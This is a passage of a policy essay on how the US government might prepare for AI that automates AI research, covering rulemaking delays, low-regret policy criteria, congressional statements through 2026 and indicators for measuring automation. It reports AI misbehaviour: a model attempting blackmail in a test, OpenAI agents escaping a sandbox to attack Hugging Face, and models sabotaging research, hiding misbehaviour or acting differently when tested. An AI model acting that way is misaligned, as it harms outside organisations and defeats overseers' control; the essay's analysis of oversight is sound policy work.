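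Even the lower two speeds make a noticeable difference. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every three months, as it does today, it will grow about 2.5-fold during the review. At double that pace, it would grow about sixfold. A similar change occurred while officials wrote the AI Action Plan, which President Trump ordered in January 2025 and they delivered 180 days later. Egan and colleagues note that the length of software task that models could complete nearly tripled in that time.

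A review only produces advice, and binding rules take much longer. Estimates of how long depend on which rules one counts and when the clock starts:

- In 2009 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, found an average of about four years across 16 rules, with a range from about one year to nearly 14.
- Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found about two and a half years for economically significant rules, counted from their first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda.
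- An article from the Cato Institute gives a median of only 13 months, though this includes some rules that agencies issued almost instantly. It argues that long delays are a problem of particular agencies and not of the whole government.

Two and a half years is a reasonable middle estimate of how long an important rule takes. If AI progress ran at twice today's pace, such a rule would take effect after five years' worth of progress at today's pace. At ten times the pace, it would take effect after 25 years' worth, or almost 11 even using the Cato figure. A statute can take as long as a rule. The CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, took over a year to get through Congress despite support from both parties.

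Nobody knows whether a tenfold speed-up will happen, and the comparison assumes the new pace is constant, though it might rise or fall. But even a doubling of the pace would be reason to start early, because a typical rule would already be badly out of date when it took effect.

Individuals also make worse decisions when they have less time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the twentieth century running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course.

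### What can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is often right to leave problems to the much more capable AI that an intelligence explosion would produce. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today will make little difference once it does. They would also put off most work on nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that three kinds of work cannot wait for more capable AI. The first is work on problems that arrive before AI is good enough to help with them, such as an attempt by a small group to seize power using moderately capable AI. The second is work that takes years even with excellent advice, such as negotiating treaties and training people. The third is reaching agreements that are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, because the winner would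 have no reason to share. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it.

For these reasons, parts of each of the five tasks can wait. Measurement is the most urgent, because a government that wants to know whether progress has sped up needs a record of how fast it was before, and METR's difficulties with Anthropic's baseline show how hard that record is to reconstruct afterwards. Legal powers and inspection technology take a long time to put in place. Officials can wait to see what happens to wages before they set the exact size of any payment, but they need a working payment system before then.

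MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to agree in advance on a "trigger point" that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. Otherwise each advance may look too modest to justify a response. Their example is when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent measures something different, but it rose from 1 percent in five months, so governments may not have long to choose a trigger before it is reached.

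### Which early measures are worth taking

The five tasks can show whether a government has prepared, but not whether it has prepared sensibly. It could earn a "done" on legal powers by passing a terrible law. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' report in August 2026, offers five criteria for policies that the country would be unlikely to regret. Such a policy should:

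1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its risks turn out to be unlikely;
4. avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid setting up a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

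More money for CAISI is easy to justify. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year, about eight times what it gets now, and earlier proposed a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, has suggested $50 million to $100 million. People who can test advanced models help defend against hackers and bioweapons whether or not AI research is ever automated, and testing need not delay anyone's use of AI. Only the fifth criterion raises much concern. The Institute for Progress also wants CAISI to place staff inside companies and pay for some of their safety work, and an agency that hands out computing subsidies can favour some companies over others. Published rules on who qualifies would reduce that risk.

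A harder case is a law that lets an official order an American company to pause specified automated research. It could meet the first criterion if Congress drew the threshold narrowly. It might help with the second, since the company could use the idle chips to serve customers. An unused power also costs little, although investors may worry about it. The fourth criterion is harder to meet, because the law would not bind Chinese companies and might fall hardest on whichever American company reported its automation most honestly. The law does worst on the fifth, because a president could use it against a company that had fallen out of favour. Whether it meets the criteria overall depends almost entirely on what it says about who sets the threshold, how soon a court reviews an order and when the order expires.

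The criteria are better at ruling out bad ideas, such as the recent proposal to ban AI data centres, which would hold back medical and commercial uses of AI along with the risky research. They also favour cheap, widely useful measures, and the ability to stop something dangerous may be neither cheap nor widely useful. None of the institute's 23 recommendations would let an official order an American company to slow its research. The institute wants CAISI to draft guidelines with risk thresholds, but it does not ask anyone to commit to following them. In a companion essay, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. Their uncertainty is reasonable, but a government that carried out all 23 recommendations could still fall short of "done" on the third and fourth tasks.

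### The case against acting early

One objection is that early rules lock in mistakes. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan, thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, yet opposes most regulation of it. Ball told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the big worry is getting stuck in "some suboptimal dynamic" and bringing about the world people want to avoid. Rules in this field do become outdated quickly. If Congress had required companies in January 2025 to report how much of their code AI wrote, Anthropic's figure would since have risen from almost nothing to over 80 percent, and it could now rise only a little further even if AI took over much more of the research.

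The Institute for Law & AI calls its reply "radical optionality". According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, governments should build the means to regulate now, such as transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and the capacity to audit companies, but hold off on heavy regulation. This answers most of Ball's worry about the first two tasks. It works less well for the third, because a legal power is itself a rule. Expiry dates help with that, as does leaving technical details to an agency that can update them.

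Ball also argues that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the public's impulses. It can respond quickly, as it did in the pandemic. Congress and the president negotiated and enacted the CARES Act, the main relief law of March 2020, in slightly over a week. Agencies can skip the usual public comments when they have "good cause", such as an emergency. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), agencies expedited 55 major rules in response to COVID-19 and cited good cause for 41 of them.

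This is the best evidence that Washington could improvise, but the pandemic was an easier case. Everyone could see it, whereas the early stages of an intelligence explosion would take place inside a company. Much of the emergency work was also sending out money, which the government knew how to do. The Small Business Administration, for example, issued more of the expedited interim rules that GAO reviewed than any other agency, and Congress had told it to skip the notice period for its pandemic loan programme. The good cause exception lets an agency issue a rule without asking for comments first, but it does not give the agency powers that Congress never granted. Moving quickly also had a drawback, since GAO found that the pandemic rules were less likely than others to include information on their economic effects.

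Critics also fear abuse, including the favouritism that Chan and colleagues warn about. But in a crisis, a government without tailored powers would probably stretch old emergency laws written for other purposes, with fewer limits suited to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about timing favours writing the limits early. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to use AI to take control of the government, but the people who stand to gain will resist such limits once they know who they are. The point about timing does less to justify the powers themselves, and someone who thinks that any president would abuse them can consistently support measurement and economic planning and oppose the rest.

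A serious objection to slowing AI research is that it could delay benefits such as medical cures. Chan and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion could bring cures forward by years or decades. If a future treatment would save 100,000 lives a year (an invented figure), each year of delay would mean 100,000 more deaths. However, four of the five tasks would not slow research, and a limit on runaway research could still allow much faster progress than today's. The objection applies mainly to when officials should slow research, although having the means to do so may tempt them to act too soon.

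Having too few safeguards also carries risks. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Egan and colleagues add that a disaster could turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades. That is a guess about politics, but it gives even people who want fast progress a reason to support some safeguards.

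Finally, a government might do better to improve its general competence than to write special plans for an event that may never come, or may come in a form nobody foresaw. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They think better decision-making is especially promising because it helps even with unforeseen problems. They note that in 2025 civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best AI models, and that government hiring often turned away skilled people who lacked formal qualifications. Fixing either problem would be worthwhile in any future. But competent officials would still lack access to data that companies keep private, and the authority to give orders that the law does not allow.

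How much special planning is worthwhile depends partly on how abrupt one expects the change to be. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a self-improvement loop within two to ten years that would overturn ordinary assumptions about what AI cannot do. Its opponents see AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually. Yet in a joint article, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), members of both camps agreed that developers should be transparent and independently audited, that governments should be able to track AI progress, and that recursive self-improvement should be monitored.

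## What officials and members of Congress have said about self-improving AI

Most hearings, letters and speeches count as "only talked about" on the scale above, but they show which officials understand the issues they may have to act on and what those officials would probably try. Since mid-2025, a small group in Congress has described automated AI research accurately and asked sensible questions about it. Many more members talk about powerful AI in general, or about hacking and lost jobs. President Trump's administration has talked mostly about staying ahead of China.

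Officials and members of Congress differ in whether they mention AI systems that build better AI systems, and in whether they treat AI mainly as a race with China. Often they do both, since someone can understand self-improving AI well and conclude that the United States should be the first to develop it.

### Before 2025

The best early example is an October 2024 national security memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, in which President Biden told the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to test frontier models for threats to national security. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the abilities to test for included helping with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, as well as the ability to "automate development and deployment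 of other models with such capabilities". The institute also had to share its findings with the president's national security adviser before a model's release.

The memorandum addresses AI self-improvement only narrowly, because "such capabilities" refers to the dangerous abilities earlier in the list. Testers had to find out whether a model could help build another model that was good at hacking or weapons design, but not whether it was speeding up AI research in general. Even so, the memorandum gave an agency a task and a way to report to the White House, and CAISI's current official description has no equivalent for automated research.

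Congress addressed the subject less directly. In September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee under Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, heard from former insiders at leading AI companies, who warned that the companies were serious about building AI as capable as people. The hearing was mainly about powerful AI in general and how little the companies told the public. That December, a House task force published a long report on AI policy. An advocacy group searched its 273 pages and found the word "catastrophic" once, in a footnote, according to the Center for AI Policy's *How Congress Dropped the Ball on AI Safety*. Counting one word is a crude measure, but it gives some idea of the task force's priorities.

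On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), as MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

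An AI of that kind would also be better than people at AI research, so self-improvement is implicit in the definition. The commission treated AGI as something a country acquires, like a bomb, and its recommendation was about getting it first. But if AI builds better AI, the first country to reach AGI would have a system that kept changing, and would have to decide how fast to let it change.

### The hearings of 2025

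On June 25, 2025, the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. The official transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), opens with the chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, describing a new Cold War with AI at its centre. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a clip from *The Matrix*, warned of a rogue AI army, and promised a bill requiring AGI to obey the law and share human values. These remarks concerned powerful AI in general, and the bill assumed that someone knows how to build AGI that way.

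Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, sometimes in ways people could not control. He asked how the United States could "best harness automated AI research and development" while keeping Chinese systems from gaining the same ability.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered that the intelligence agencies urgently needed resources to find out whether Chinese systems could do AI research. Clark added that the government should work with American companies on the risks, since nobody would want a system that occasionally tries to blackmail people to design its own successor. (Anthropic had recently published a test in which its model did attempt blackmail.)

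Moran then asked what red line the Chinese must not cross. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, answered that it would be dangerous for anyone to reach the point at which an AI could take control of its own destiny and "build its successors". Moran agreed that this was "a critical red line" and immediately returned to the subject of winning the race.

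The two did not quite agree. If the danger begins when AI builds its own successors, getting there before China would not remove that danger. It might still be better than getting there second, which was presumably Moran's view. But a government that believed both would want a way to stop at that point and check that the system was safe, and nobody at the hearing worked out how to do that.

Two Democrats asked related questions. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own advanced systems, with consequences for everyone else, and requested written answers because she had run out of time. Ro Khanna of California asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require checks by an outside party. Clark thought it was too early for that because nobody had yet agreed on the tests. He said standard tests should ideally exist within a year, a period that ended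 in June 2026.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and policy researcher, called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Mowshowitz was less impressed in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a long commentary. He welcomed some excellent questions but thought most of the session rested on the assumption that what matters is whether democracies or autocracies win. The transcript supports both views. It includes an exchange on automated research, which takes up about two of its 78 pages.

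In September 2025, a House Oversight subcommittee led by Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, held a hearing on the future of AI. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, read out almost all of I. J. Good's 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion and asked for recent examples of AI improving itself (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, answered that models already did much of the coding at AI companies. He also cited AlphaEvolve, a Google system that designs algorithms.

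Mace asked what it would take to reach the point "where AI is creating its own AI", and what the biggest concern would then be. Hammond answered that people would lose control of the systems or of how widely powerful abilities spread. He had already told the members that fully automated research might still run short of computing power, data or energy, and that nobody knew where the process would stop. His first recommendation was that the government monitor frontier capabilities in real time, so that it would not be "the last one to know".

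Hammond gave a good summary of the subject, but not all of the six members who attended took it in. He had called 2026 "a pretty aggressive expectation" for self-improving AI and thought it more likely to arrive sometime this decade, but John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, then told the other witnesses that Hammond had said 2026. Burlison moved on to farm machinery, European regulation and the electricity supply. Another witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, was far more sceptical about AGI and wanted Congress to concentrate on bias, privacy and jobs. That is a respectable position, and most of the subcommittee's Democrats spent their time on those issues.

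### The administration's view

In May 2025, Vice President Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up enormously. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if it had to, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

President Trump presented the AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, by declaring that America would win. Some of its measures would help with self-improving AI. Hammond pointed out to Mace's subcommittee that the plan prioritizes research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work. It also calls for testing frontier models for national security risks. But the risks it lists are mainly cyberattacks and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. It does not list AI that speeds up AI research, and it has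 no measures for a sudden change of pace.

In an August 2025 post on X, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, dismissed the prediction that the leading model would improve itself and leave all others behind. He attributed the prediction to "doomers" and wrote that the leading models were instead clustered around similar scores, and that competition among several companies was healthy.

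This was fair evidence that self-improvement was not yet giving one company a runaway lead, since its rivals' models would then have fallen behind. It is weaker evidence against acceleration itself, because several companies could speed up together. Sacks was also writing before the period in which METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as they had earlier.

Michael Kratsios, who directs OSTP, has spoken mostly about adoption, American exports and the dangers of regulation. He appeared at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on the Action Plan, *AI've Got a Plan* (2025), and two weeks later told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. His statement was about AI in general, but it matters for self-improving AI because any limit that also bound China would need some kind of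 international agreement, though the two governments could make one without a new global body.

In 2026 the administration's tone changed more than its stated reasoning. President Trump signed a cybersecurity order in June and the voluntary accord with six companies in September. He also had agencies rename all AI "super intelligence". This makes official statements harder to interpret, because an official who warned about superintelligence in 2025 probably meant a system far beyond human ability, while the same phrase today may refer to an ordinary chatbot.

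### Claude Mythos and the letters of spring 2026

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has raised automated AI research more persistently than anyone else in Congress whose letters are public, and he started before the events that alarmed his colleagues. In early March 2026 he wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about a new Pentagon panel on advanced AI. In the letter, which his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he asked whether AI could become good enough at AI research to produce "rapid capability amplification", also called recursive improvement. He also asked whether this could give one country a lasting lead, whether Chinese leaders were aiming for it, and how the United States would know if they were close.

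Those are good questions for an intelligence agency, but they are all about China, and the companies closest to automating their research at that time were American.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write programs to exploit them. More than 99 percent of the flaws had no fix yet. Anthropic gave the model only to selected customers, but unauthorised users reportedly gained access through an outside supplier.

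Nine days later, members of a House Oversight subcommittee met AI executives and academics at a roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reposted by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a nervous discussion. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not deal with AI's effects. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill everyone but thought the government should fund safety research seriously.

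According to the reporting, nobody at the roundtable brought up AI that builds AI. Participants feared powerful AI in general, and they also spent time on deepfake pornography, the war with Iran and federal workers' use of chatbots.

A May 13 letter from 35 House members, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats, was much more precise (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, mainly about how to handle the flood of software flaws that models like Mythos would find. They also argued that Mythos was a sign of broader progress in coding and reasoning. They thought the next such jump might come in weapons-related science or in AI research itself, before agencies had time to adjust.

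The sixth of their seven requests was for a process to detect such jumps. Agencies would identify when models reached new thresholds, including in "successor model development". The members said these jumps could "materially shorten the time government and industry have to respond". Chan and colleagues make the same argument for early preparation. The bipartisan group, which includes Moolenaar, Moran, Krishnamoorthi and Khanna, also wanted prompt briefings for Congress and plans for emergencies such as the theft of a model. They asked Cairncross for a staff briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45.

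The number of signatures may overstate support for the clause on AI research, which takes up a small part of a long letter, because some members may have signed out of concern about hacked banks. The letter's footnotes cite two papers from the Institute for Progress, so think tanks probably supplied some of its detail. Still, the members' staff had to approve the letter, and in the clause the members request a procedure that an agency could set up.

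Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was considering executive action on AI security, but that internal disagreements had delayed it.

Sen. Jim Banks wrote to senior officials on the same day as the House members did. In his letter, he wrote that the point at which AI is better than humans at making AI breakthroughs may be the most meaningful threshold yet proposed (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). He said such AI could lead to "rapid and self-reinforcing improvements" and that America "must reach this threshold before the PRC" (the People's Republic of China).

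The rest of the letter is more cautious than this apparent call to race. Banks doubted that anyone could yet keep very powerful systems under control. He asked what companies should have to tell the government about models before release, and what would happen if a company decided, for financial or political reasons, to stop voluntarily sharing information. He rejected arms control with China because it would be hard to verify and China might cheat. Instead, he proposed that the United States ask China to adopt any measure that the United States would want to adopt alone, even knowing that China might cheat.

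The test is useful for safety measures that impose little burden, such as reporting dangerous incidents, but not for a pause in automated research, which is the measure most likely to look worthwhile only if China pauses too.

In June Banks wrote again, welcoming Trump's cybersecurity order and asking for more. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026), he urged officials to consider that AI could become able to improve itself without human intervention, and to include that risk in any voluntary federal testing. The race was no longer his main point, and his request roughly matched what Biden's memorandum had ordered 20 months earlier.

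Other committees were still discussing older subjects. At a Senate Banking hearing six days later, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat, said that Congress could "no longer be a bystander" as AI's risks grew. The committee's Democrats pressed for a vote on a bill to keep advanced chips out of China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

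### The Hugging Face break-in and the alarm of September

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a way out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, apparently to help with their assigned task. Hundreds of agents took part. Hugging Face detected the intrusion several days before OpenAI realised its own system was responsible. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

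Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in affected the debate over self-improving AI, although neither was an example of AI improving itself. Mythos showed that a dangerous ability can arrive suddenly as a result of general progress. The break-in involved a model that the public could not use, which showed that rules tied to public release would miss some of the danger.

In early August, Sen. Jim Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the government can rely on testing before sale for most products, but for AI it has to consider models that only a company's staff can use (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). He took the phrase "undisclosed-models loophole" from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He asked, among other things, when companies expect AI to speed up AI research substantially, and how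 the government could work with them to prepare for AI agents that do such research internally.

Banks asked the Treasury that question but could also have asked companies. Three months later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Nineteen House Democrats responded differently to the same incidents, asking Speaker Mike Johnson on August 10 to schedule public hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They called the break-ins a possible "canary in the coal mine" and warned that AI could displace millions of workers, but they did not mention AI that builds AI. Their demand may still have been the more useful one for anyone worried about self-improving AI, because chief executives under oath would have had to say how much of their companies' research was being done by AI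 models.

Johnson was not required to act, and little happened through August. On September 4, Irwin (2026) noted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate would be away until September 14 even as more incidents came to light. One was another OpenAI case, from May, in which agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up shares in the company, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

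Members of Congress wanted very different responses. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill with Moran to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Moran asked for prudence, writing that "we need AI to flourish".

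A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The same member supported a select committee because staff would then not have to learn about AI themselves. Support for a select committee is therefore poor evidence that a member is worried.

Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. The House had four working days left before the election, and Johnson planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. Agence France-Presse reported in *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), carried by eNCA, that lawmakers had urgent warnings but little agreement on whether or how to intervene.

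The most direct engagement so far came in September. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont arranged a private bipartisan briefing for September 16 with AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). A week later, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

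Khanna's planned bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, would make self-improving AI illegal until the federal government had safeguards in place, with criminal penalties for offenders, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). A ban on superintelligence alone might take effect too late, because a company could automate nearly all its research before it had any model that a court would call superintelligent. A ban on self-improving AI could take effect in time, but it would have to define the term. A loose definition would cover every frontier company today. If the definition covered only AI that improves itself with no human taking part, a company could stay legal by keeping a few people in the process.

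Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who had been worried about AI for years, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. The investigation ran through the Senate subcommittee he chaired, which officially covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Andy Kim of New Jersey was its senior Democrat.

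On September 30, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, gave testimony to the Senate. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo 2026) is almost entirely about automated AI research. He said people are now like managers of AI employees. After full automation, they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on. He guessed there was about a 50 percent chance of full automation by the end of 2028. Six weeks later, his organisation's forecasters moved their dates earlier.

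Kokotajlo told the senators that companies should be much more open and that the government should move computing power away from automating research. Inviting him as a witness did not commit the senators to anything, but a Republican chairman had held a public hearing on the subject in which China was not the main theme.

### How common real engagement is

| Date | Statement | Names AI building AI? | Main concern |
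|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Biden's memorandum | Yes, for building dangerous models | Testing |
| November 2024 | US-China Commission | No | Race with China |
| May 2025 | Vance on *AI 2027* | Yes, by discussing the scenario | Race with China |
| June 2025 | Moran's questions | Yes | Race with China, some worry about control |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | No | Race with China |
| August 2025 | Sacks's post | Yes, to dismiss it | Competition among companies |
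| September 2025 | Burlison and Mace | Yes | Loss of control |
| March 2026 | Banks to Hegseth | Yes | Race with China |
| April 2026 | House roundtable | Not in the published account | Powerful AI in general |
| May 2026 | 35 House members | Yes, in one request of seven | Hacking |
| May 2026 | Banks to senior officials | Yes | Race with China, some worry about control |
| June 2026 | Banks on the cybersecurity order | Yes | Testing |
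| August 2026 | Banks to Bessent | Yes | Unreleased models |
| August 2026 | Casar and colleagues | No | Hacking and jobs |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar's ban | No, it targets superintelligence | Powerful AI in general |
| September 2026 | Khanna's planned bill | Yes | Loss of control |

This list makes policymakers seem more attentive to self-improving AI than they are, because it omits the many hearings on chips, chatbots and data centres where the subject never came up. It also includes Banks four times. The 35 signatories of the May letter make up 8 percent of the House, and only a few of them have raised automated research in their own words.

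Before September 2026, the members who described self-improvement most precisely were Republicans (Banks in the Senate, and Moran, Burlison and Mace in the House), although Democrats are generally keener to regulate AI companies. One likely reason is that Republicans encountered the idea as a national security issue. A senator who wants to stay ahead of China has reason to care about a technology that might make the leader impossible to catch. Democrats more often came to AI through concerns about jobs, discrimination and corporate power, for which it matters less how a company produces its next model. Exceptions include Khanna, and the idea also appears in the title of one bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act.

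Competition with China makes policymakers pay attention to AI, but it also affects which remedies they will consider. Members of Congress who think mainly about China tend to support measurement, better security for models and more work by the intelligence agencies. They are less likely to support slowing research because they fear it would give China the lead. Members who fear powerful AI in general are more open to a pause, but they have usually asked for fewer of the measurements that would show when to order one.

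Some of the discussion has also taken place in committees that can do little about self-improving AI. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party can investigate and recommend, but it cannot send bills to the floor. Hawley's subcommittee, an unlikely venue, held the Senate's most direct hearing on automated research. House Energy and Commerce, House Science and Senate Commerce have more control over technology law and CAISI's future. Some of their members, including Robert Latta, Doris Matsui and Jay Obernolte, signed the May letter, so there is some knowledge of the issue on these committees.

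A new committee might bring these people together. In November, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, proposed a joint House and Senate committee specifically on automated AI research. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party, which suggests that concern about such research is no longer mostly Republican. In September, Solender's sources thought a House select committee had a decent chance if Democrats won, although existing committees might resist losing jurisdiction and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was undecided.

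Democrats won both chambers by wide margins in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Before the election, Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said that AI should be one of the next Congress's top priorities. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. If so, the company leaders whom Casar wanted to question under oath may have to testify.

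It is less clear that voters asked for this, since candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, AI did not seem to have decided many races, but strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The winners therefore have a mandate to act on AI, but they need not start with automated research. The change of control also moves Banks, Moran and Hawley into the minority, where they lose the power to call hearings. Any bill that Democrats pass will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

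## Measuring how far companies have automated AI research

No federal agency can currently tell Congress how much of the research at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic is done by AI systems. The government usually first sees a new model around the time of its release, and by then the company may have used it for research for months. If AI progress sped up sharply, the evidence would appear inside the companies first. Unreleased models were already an important part of the evidence in METR's partly redacted assessment of Anthropic.

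The version of a model that a company uses internally can also do more than the version it sells. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions for their staff, which comply with any request. Companies may also let internal systems write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Once a product is on sale, users complain about it, academics test it and competitors analyze it, whatever its maker discloses. An internal model gets none of this outside scrutiny. It can also change from day to day as staff retrain it and connect it to new tools, so there may be no launch date around which an inspector could plan a test.

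### Fourteen indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete list of things to measure. Its 14 indicators cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people still have the research under control. For control, the paper proposes tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap, because AI systems can produce more work than people can review and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge to spot errors. It could also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and free up staff time for checking.

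| Indicator | What it measures | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research tests | How well models do tasks such as replicating papers or choosing which ideas to try | Real research is messier than a test, and answers may have leaked into the training data |
| 2. Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve on what AI does alone | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
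| 3. Planted sabotage | How often a company's checks catch an AI system that staff have told to sabotage research | It does not show whether models would try this unprompted |
| 4. Misalignment tests | Whether models tend to cheat, scheme or sabotage | Models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them |
| 5. Computing efficiency | How much less computing power a given result needs each year | People and bigger experiments also improve efficiency |
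| 6. Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI helps them | People are bad at judging this |
| 7. AI in high-stakes decisions | What part AI plays in choices such as when to start a training run or release a model | Staff may wave through an AI recommendation and record it as their own decision |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including checking AI's work | An hour of review may be careful or careless |
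| 9. Defects in AI's work | The share of AI-written code and analyses with faults, at each level of human review | A company that looks less hard finds fewer faults |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | A company with poor detection can report zero |
| 11. Research staff | The number, seniority and performance of researchers | Companies hire and fire for many other reasons |
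| 12. Use of computing power | How a company divides its chips among research activities | One job can serve several purposes, so the company can pick a convenient label |
| 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending | Dearer chips raise it without any extra automation |
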